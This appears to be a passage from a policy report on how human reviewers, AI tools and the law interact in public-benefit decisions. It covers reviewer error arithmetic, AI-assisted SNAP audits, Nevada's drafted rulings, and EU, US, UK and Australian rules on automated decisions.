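The agency starts with 2,000 wrong decisions and ends with 3,740. The reviewers correctly leave 97% of the sound decisions unchanged, but there are 49 times as many sound decisions as wrong ones, so the reviewers introduce more errors than they fix. This would be true even if they caught every existing error, because they would correct 2,000 decisions and wrongly change 2,940.

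The balance changes if reviewers make fewer mistaken changes, if more of the original decisions are wrong, or if the agency chooses more carefully what to review:

| Arrangement | Errors fixed | Sound decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions before | Wrong decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,200 | 2,940 | 2,000 | 3,740 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of errors | 1,800 | 2,940 | 2,000 | 3,140 |
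| Reviewers overturn only 1% of sound decisions | 1,200 | 980 | 2,000 | 1,780 |
| 10% of the original decisions are wrong | 6,000 | 2,700 | 10,000 | 6,700 |
| A colleague must confirm each change | 1,080 | 588 | 2,000 | 1,508 |
| Review covers 10,000 cases that contain 1,200 of the errors | 720 | 264 | 2,000 | 1,544 |

The example with a colleague assumes that he confirms 90% of the justified changes and 20% of the mistaken ones. If the original reviewers check every case, they correct about as many errors as they introduce when about 4.8% of decisions are wrong, since 0.60 × 4.8% is roughly 0.03 × 95.2%.

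All these rates are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own. It could mix cases with known answers into reviewers' normal work, including many where the decision was sound. Counting only the errors that reviewers catch would make the original example look like a success.

Counting decisions also treats every error as equally harmful. If all 100,000 decisions were refusals, the review would give 1,200 eligible people their benefit and pay 2,940 ineligible people. The review would still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal did at least two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment, which is plausible for food or medical care. If the decisions were approvals, the same review would stop 1,200 improper payments and take the benefit away from 2,940 eligible people.

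Real error rates can be far above 2%. Magesh and colleagues cite a figure of 44% for incorrect SNAP denials, though the federal measure behind it also counts procedural faults such as a defective notice. Errors are even more common among appealed decisions, because people appeal when they think a decision is wrong. This helps explain why Tennessee's Medicaid programme conceded most appeals filed on time, and why a careful review of appeals is much less likely to do net harm than a quick review of every decision.

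### Sending reviewers to the right cases

American states have a new financial reason to check SNAP cases before paying. From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay a share of its benefit costs, starting at 5%. States cannot afford to check every case thoroughly, so *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated different ways to choose which cases to check.

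A statistical risk model can rank cases, but the reviewer then has to search for a mistake that may not exist. A language model could instead compare the documents in a file with what the caseworker entered and flag a specific discrepancy, such as wages that do not match a payslip. In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. He also assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, that four in five flags point to a real error, and that the reviewer corrects 80% of those. Each correction from a flag therefore takes 5 / (0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 7.8 minutes. If one in five of the parts searched without a flag contained an error, each correction would take 10 / (0.20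 × 0.50) = 100 minutes. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions and found that the advantage usually held, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well generative AI finds SNAP errors in practice.

The simulation assumes that reviewers may miss errors but never make a correct payment wrong, so the calculation leaves out the largest number in the example above. It also uses records of households that receive SNAP, which exclude people whom the state wrongly turned away. A state that used the results to plan its reviews could reduce its penalty without helping any of those people. AI flags also miss jobs that applicants never mentioned, because the file has no record of them. A risk score might still send a reviewer to such a case.

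### Nevada's drafted rulings

In 2024 Nevada's employment department agreed to pay Google about $1.4 million for a generative AI system that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts and case documents. A human referee reviews each draft and makes the decision. State officials expected the system to cut the time needed to write a ruling from several hours to as little as five minutes in some cases. It is unclear how widely referees now use the drafts or how often they change them.

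Faster rulings would help people who are waiting for money, and a model's draft may include a detail of the testimony that a tired referee would forget. But an hour of testimony runs to roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read, so a referee who spends five minutes on a draft has to rely on her memory of the hearing to catch misstated testimony. Writing the ruling herself would have forced her to go back to the evidence. A factual error could also be hard to undo, because Nevada's courts generally accept the agency's findings of fact if some evidence supports them.

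Green notes that people can make better use of an algorithm's advice if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. Nevada could ask referees to record their conclusion and the main facts before the draft appears. This would take longer than five minutes, but the department could see how often the draft changed a referee's mind, and someone could check whether the changes were for the better.

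### What agencies check after approval

Reviewers depend on their organisation to give them time, information and a way to report faults. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from different agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how their organisations supervise digital projects.

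In these agencies, separate units or individuals were responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and they could veto a project. Project teams consulted them at set points, such as when a project began, used a new kind of data, moved from prototype to wider use or added a feature. Once a project had approval, the agencies generally did not treat oversight as a continuing task. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

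Separate compliance units have an important advantage, because a data protection officer who does not answer to the project manager can refuse without fear of missing the manager's deadline. But officials often described the relationship as adversarial. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to the compliance units, which may have removed useful ideas as well as risky ones. Staff in ordinary departments were already overworked and saw supervising imperfect software as a further burden. Officials reported better results where technical, legal and operational staff worked together in a steering group from the start.

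Requiring approval at set events suits software that changes only when the agency changes it. An AI agent can start behaving differently because its supplier updates the model, another department alters a database or citizens ask new kinds of questions, and none of these necessarily triggers a new approval. Even ordinary software can escape this oversight. Australia's benefit cancellations became unlawful when parliament amended the law, although the software stayed the same.

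Schmitz and colleagues recommend central coordination, with more of the daily supervision done by the departments that use an agent. This would put oversight closer to people who know what a normal case looks like, but it would add to the work of busy departments. They would need time for it, and screens that describe what the agent did in the terms they use at work rather than in technical measures.

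Six interviews cannot show how common these arrangements are, even in Germany. The researchers recruited all six officials through a course on AI in the public sector that the lead researcher coordinated, so these officials probably knew and cared more about AI than most civil servants. The agencies' lack of continuous checks is still believable because it fits failures elsewhere, such as HMRC's unreported change to its child benefit checks.

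### When citizens use AI too

People can now write a long appeal or complaint in minutes with AI, which may leave reviewers less time for each case. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in the number or complexity of requests to public bodies in 11 countries. Government officials attributed 58 of them at least partly to citizens' use of AI. For the other 26, only third parties, such as news outlets or professional publications, made that link.

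Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, saw their caseload rise by 55% in 2025 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some of the letters were over 4,000 pages long. In the Netherlands, public bodies received more objections to property valuations, and in Brazil people submitted AI-generated medical certificates with claims for disability benefit. Most of the 84 surges the researchers examined seem to come from ordinary people acting in good faith. In 87% of cases, a language model wrote text while a human still dealt with the website or form. The researchers had not yet seen agents complete whole procedures on their own.

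The dataset cannot prove that AI caused the surges, because the researchers included a surge only if someone had already blamed AI for it. They started with 2,288 candidate services and kept fewer than one in 20. They have no comparison group of similar services that people could not easily approach with AI, and only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures. Some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Changes in the law, a weak economy or an easier online form could also have increased requests.

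Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. This is somewhat convincing, but officials read the same news, so their judgments may not be independent, and an agency with a backlog may find it convenient to blame AI. Officials are more believable when they describe a text, such as a complaint that cites nonexistent laws, than when they explain a rise in numbers. They may also underestimate AI use, because they may not notice it when people use AI to fill in short, standard forms.

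If the number of reviewers stays the same, a surge in cases leaves them less time for each one. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each of 24 cases a day would have less than 13 minutes for each if her caseload rose by 55%. The time pressure could make her rely more on the computer's recommendations.

Governments can respond by making it harder to apply or complain. They did so in 14 of the 84 cases, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Fees, limits on the number of requests and compulsory in-person appointments are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges. But they fall hardest on people who are poor or struggle with bureaucracy, whom AI might otherwise have helped to make a valid claim. Charging for a benefit application is also illegal in many places. A fee per request does not limit the length of each submission, which matters when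 someone sends a 4,000-page letter. A page limit would, but people with complicated cases would need to be able to ask for an exception.

Authorities can instead handle more cases. In 21 of the surges they introduced AI tools, usually for a single step such as sorting comments or detecting forged certificates. In another 13 they made small changes to the service. Larger reforms, such as forms prefilled with data the state already holds, would help citizens and staff but can take years. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments identify their most exposed services now and connect them to digital identity systems, which can enforce a limit per person without charging anyone.

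SNAP call centres in Missouri show how much extra capacity an agency may need, even without a surge caused by AI. Court records from 2021 to 2023 cover four centres, and at three of them callers abandoned more than half of calls on average. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) used the records to build a mathematical model of the queue. People who need food assistance often ring again after hanging up, which makes later queues longer, but a standard staffing formula assumes that they do not call back. For one centre and one target, the formula gave a staffing level 85% lower than the new model's.

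The state estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to bring waits below two minutes. According to the model, it could meet that target without hiring anyone by cutting the time spent on each call by 75%, or by asking people to renew their benefit once a year instead of every six months. With 50 more staff, halving call times would be enough. These estimates are for a single centre and depend partly on the researchers' assumptions about how often callers give up and try again.

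Calls at that centre took about 22 minutes on average, so a 75% cut would leave five and a half minutes. An AI tool that collected documents beforehand might save some of that time without harm, but employees spend part of the rest asking follow-up questions and discovering errors in records. Yearly renewal would reduce the number of calls without shortening them. The state would then learn of some income changes later, and would probably overpay a few households in the meantime.

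## What the law requires when an agent helps decide a benefit

Many rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person took part, but they rarely specify how much time or attention that person must give. Suppose a shop worker applies for a means-tested benefit after her employer cuts her hours. An AI agent collects her payslips and tax record. The record still reflects her old hours, so the agent calculates that she earns too much and proposes a refusal. An official opens the file and approves the refusal thirty seconds later.

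At a normal reading speed of 250 words a minute, he could have read about 125 words in the 30 seconds he spent on the case. At that pace he could approve 840 refusals in a seven-hour day. He had the power to reject the proposal, but he would have noticed the conflict between the payslips and the tax record only if the agent had put it at the top of his screen.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

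The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The shop worker's agent is clearly one of these systems.

An AI agent that helps decide a benefit is still classified as high-risk when an official approves the outcome. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, classification depends on a system's intended use, and human involvement alone cannot change it. The Commission's *Essential Services* gives an almost identical example: a system that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a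 case handler.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. The Commission's examples of exempt tools include one that translates applications and one that summarises medical reports, provided that the case handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. That review may not happen, because an official with thirty seconds would read only the summary.

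The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case.

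Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and how those affected can complain. Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help the shop worker a great deal if it included the income figure and its source.

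None of these articles sets a minimum time for review. A regulator could reasonably argue that an official with 840 files a day lacks the "necessary support", but the agency could reply that he has the training, the authority and a button for rejecting the proposal. Even if the regulator won, it might not be able to fine the agency, because each member state decides how far public authorities can be fined.

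The shop worker also cannot rely on most of these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. A system already in use by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launched its agent in November 2027 could therefore have 32 months after the December date to comply. It is unclear whether a supplier's routine update of the underlying language model would count as a significant change and end that period early.

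Claimants probably cannot use the right to an explanation before December 2027 either. The right is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them is postponed.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the AI Act's transparency obligations generally apply from 2 August 2026. If the agent writes to the shop worker to ask for a missing payslip, she should be told that it is software, unless that is obvious. But until the postponed duties apply, the Act does not require anyone to tell her that the same software proposed the refusal.

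### When a proposal is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and already covers this case. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect. The dispute would be over whether the decision was "solely" automated, since an official approved the refusal.

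The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

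The court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had made no decision, or from the bank, which did not know how the score worked. The ruling also strengthened the article. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

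By the same reasoning, the agent's proposal could be the real decision on the shop worker's claim. SCHUFA involved two organisations, whereas here one agency runs the agent and employs the official, so a court might instead ask whether the official's part was genuine. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 would help the shop worker. They require more than a "token gesture" from a reviewer, who must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

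Proving that a review was token is harder. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. A careful official who catches 12 of the errors and agrees with everything else approves 98.8% of the proposals, compared with 100% for an official who approves everything without reading it. A court that looked only at the approval rate would treat them alike. Better evidence would be how long each official had the file open, or their results on test cases with known answers.

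Winning this argument would not give the shop worker her benefit. National law can authorise fully automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. German social agencies, for example, may automate a decision when nothing about the case requires an official to handle it, but they must consider relevant facts the claimant has supplied that the automated procedure would miss. Under a rule like that, the agency's mistake would be to ignore her payslips, and the thirty seconds would matter mainly as evidence that it had ignored them.

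### Notice and a hearing in the United States

American constitutional law puts less weight on who or what made the first decision. The Due Process Clause applies when the government takes away a protected interest, such as a benefit someone already receives. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments. An impartial person must decide from the evidence at the hearing.

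Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much protection is required by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden it would place on the government. The Supreme Court decided that disability payments could stop before a hearing, partly because eligibility was based mostly on medical reports and did not depend on financial need. A means-tested benefit is closer to the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, which could not stop before a hearing.

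The test can be applied to the thirty seconds. Suppose 2% of the proposed refusals are wrong, and ten more minutes on each would let the official catch 60% of those. If his time costs $45 an hour, the extra review costs $7.50 per file:

7.50 / (0.02 × 0.60) = $625 per wrongful refusal prevented

If 10% of the proposals were wrong, the cost would fall to $125. Both figures leave out the correct refusals he might overturn by mistake. Courts do not usually calculate this way, but the example shows why the agent's error rate matters so much to the constitutional argument. A claimant is unlikely to know that rate unless the agency has measured and published it.

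As a new applicant, the shop worker has a weaker constitutional claim than someone already receiving the benefit. The Supreme Court has never settled whether due process protects applicants, though many lower courts have held that it does. Federal statutes still entitle people refused Medicaid or SNAP to a hearing. These protections apply whatever software the agency uses. In Tennessee, for example, a court found the state's Medicaid notices unlawful. But the protections mostly help people who challenge a refusal, and the official's quick approval is lawful in itself.

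### What M-25-21 asks of federal agencies

Federal agencies also have to follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone. OMB presumes this includes AI used to decide requests for critical benefits, check continuing eligibility or detect fraud. As in the EU, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

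An agency that uses high-impact AI has to follow seven practices:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review
- monitor the system for harm and for changes after deployment
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate
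- let users and the public give feedback

The agency must stop using a system that does not comply, but its chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer approves them, although people should be able to opt out when possible.

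An agency could try to avoid these duties by arguing that the official's judgement, not the agent's proposal, was the principal basis for the refusal. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process without being its principal basis. The argument would be weak if the official approved the proposal in thirty seconds, but the agency itself would be the first to rule on it. The shop worker cannot sue under the memorandum, because it creates no rights for the public. It also does not bind the states, so the practices would apply if the Social Security Administration used an agent on her SSI claim, but not if state officials used one on her Medicaid or SNAP claim.

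Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed an independent review as incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for either of its two high-impact uses.

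The Department of Energy reclassified two uses from high-impact to not high-impact, including Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. But they meant the agencies no longer had to follow the practices for high-impact systems, and no outside body had to approve them. Waivers were rare. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid at the federal level, was among the departments that had not posted an updated inventory or answered FedScoop.

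### Britain allows automated decisions, with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its general restriction with rules, in force since February 2026, that allow most fully automated decisions. An agency that fully automates a significant decision must tell the person about it, let her respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a disability benefit would be harder to automate than the shop worker's benefit.

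The Act treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This is clearer than the old wording, and a thirty-second approval would probably not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations on what does count, which could remove the remaining uncertainty or lower the standard.

The safeguards give the agency an incentive to maintain that the official's approval was meaningful, because it has to offer the shop worker human intervention if it admits that its agent decides. Maintaining this removes these duties, although her case may have received no more attention. In practice she would probably rely on the ordinary right to ask for reconsideration and then appeal to a tribunal, which she has whoever made the decision. British social security law has allowed computers to make benefit decisions since 1998, provided that an official is responsible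 for operating them.

Claimants can look for information about the agent in a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government requires central departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. GOV.UK Chat has such a record. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and local councils do not have to follow it. Each record describes a tool in general, so it might disclose that an official approves every refusal but not how long the official spent on a particular claimant's case.

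### A letter that nobody had decided to send

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen when no human has made a decision. A tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter to a man who owed tax and interest. The letter seemed to accept a payment of about A$839,000 that included the interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him he still owed more interest.

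The Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The official had not decided to cancel the remaining interest, so the letter did not record a decision, despite what it appeared to promise. Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, argued that the legal meaning of a decision must adapt to technology, because machines increasingly produce results that no person has thought through.

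The official who handled the shop worker's claim did reach a conclusion, however hastily, so the refusal would count as a decision. But if the agent had sent a letter approving her claim before anyone looked at it, the agency could say, by the majority's reasoning, that it had never decided to pay her. If the agent had sent a refusal in the same way, she might have no decision to challenge, though she could insist that the agency still had to make one.

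Australian social security law avoids much of this difficulty by treating certain computer outputs as decisions made by an official. *Pintarich* therefore matters most where a statute has no such rule. The general framework that the Australian government is developing could extend the rule to all automated decisions. It would then be harder for an agency to deny that a letter sent by its software was a decision.

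### Chatbots, contractors and chains of agencies

The agent in this case proposes a decision within a single agency. The rules fit less well when a system only gives information, a contractor runs it, or several agencies supply the facts:

| Law | System that only informs | Contractor runs the agent | Several agencies involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must disclose that it is AI, but has few other duties | Covered if it acts for a public authority | Linked agents can count as one system |
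| GDPR Article 22 | No decision, so it does not apply | Could be treated as making the decision | Each body answers for its own processing |
| US due process | Offers little against wrong advice | The agency answers for the decision | Each agency answers for its own decision |
| M-25-21 | Usually not high-impact | The agency must ensure compliance | States are outside it |
| British rules | No decision, but the register can cover it | The agency usually stays responsible | Each body answers for its own processing |

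The EU's treatment of informational systems has an odd result. The Commission's draft classes a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's claim. A public chatbot that gives the shop worker the same wrong answer before she applies would probably not be high-risk, even though the answer may stop her from applying. The public chatbot arguably evaluates her eligibility if it applies the rules to her own income, but the draft's examples treat as out of scope a system that uses anonymised data to match people with support services and fill in their applications. In the United States, America.gov may fall into OMB's high-impact category once it can submit applications, because the category's list includes people's ability to apply for critical benefits.

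When a contractor supplies the system, responsibility depends partly on who controls it. The European Commission treats a broadly marketed general-purpose system as high-risk unless the supplier clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. If a benefit agency adapts the system to assess claims despite such an exclusion, the agency can take on the provider's duties as well as its own. This makes the body that chose the risky use responsible, but a small agency may be unable to examine the model. The SCHUFA ruling would only sometimes help a claimant hold the contractor responsible, because SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account, whereas a government contractor often processes data on the agency's instructions.

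The law is even harder to apply when agents work across agencies. The European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they influence an individual decision, so an agency could not avoid the rules by splitting the work into steps that look harmless. But this would only settle how to classify the system, not which agency is responsible for an error. If the tax authority's agent passes the old earnings to the benefit agency's agent, each agency can say that its own part worked correctly. A deployer has to check input data only to the extent that it controls the data, and the benefit agency does not control the tax record.

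Older data rules are more useful here. In both the EU and Britain, the shop worker can ask the tax authority to correct the record, and the authority must normally pass the correction on to the bodies that received the record. A 1988 American law on computer matching goes further. It generally requires agencies to verify the information independently, notify the person and give her time to contest it before they stop or finally refuse a federal benefit because of a match. A similar rule would have spared many British families whose child benefit stopped because of border records. But the American law covers organised matching programmes, and it is unclear whether it would apply to an agent that looks up one claimant at a time.

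Most of the software behind the failures in Australia and the United States would also fall outside the new AI rules. M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules people have written, and the AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Robodebt's averaging was arithmetic, and Tennessee's Medicaid software applied coded rules. Article 22 and due process are not limited to AI. An agency could avoid the AI duties by replacing its agent with fixed-rule software, even if that software made the same mistake about the shop worker's income.

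### Would more duties delay useful services?

Many governments worry that these duties will keep helpful tools from the public. The AI Act's *Recital 58* says the law should not hamper innovation in public administration. Vought told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements and treat governance as a way to speed up safe adoption. The European Parliament and Council justified their postponement by saying that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

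Delay does harm people. If an agent would shorten the wait for a decision by two weeks for 10,000 claimants a month, delaying it six months for extra paperwork would make 60,000 people wait two weeks longer, and some of them would fall behind with their rent. Heavy duties on new systems also protect old ones, because an agency can keep a slow and inaccurate manual process without assessing its effect on anyone's rights. A small agency might drop a useful project because it has nobody to write the assessment.

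But the rules already leave room for many of the most useful tools. In the EU, an agency can often translate applications, route them to the right office or summarise documents without taking on the high-risk duties, and American agencies can run small pilots. American agencies also had ample notice of their deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the government first asked agencies for similar practices in March 2024, two years before the deadline.

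The duties also differ in how burdensome they are and whom they help. A long assessment that nobody reads may delay a service without protecting anyone, so there is a good case for shorter forms and shared templates. Giving claimants the facts behind a refusal is much harder to object to. The system already holds the income figure the agent used and the source of that figure, so printing both in the letter would cost almost nothing. The shop worker would then see at once that the tax record was out of date.
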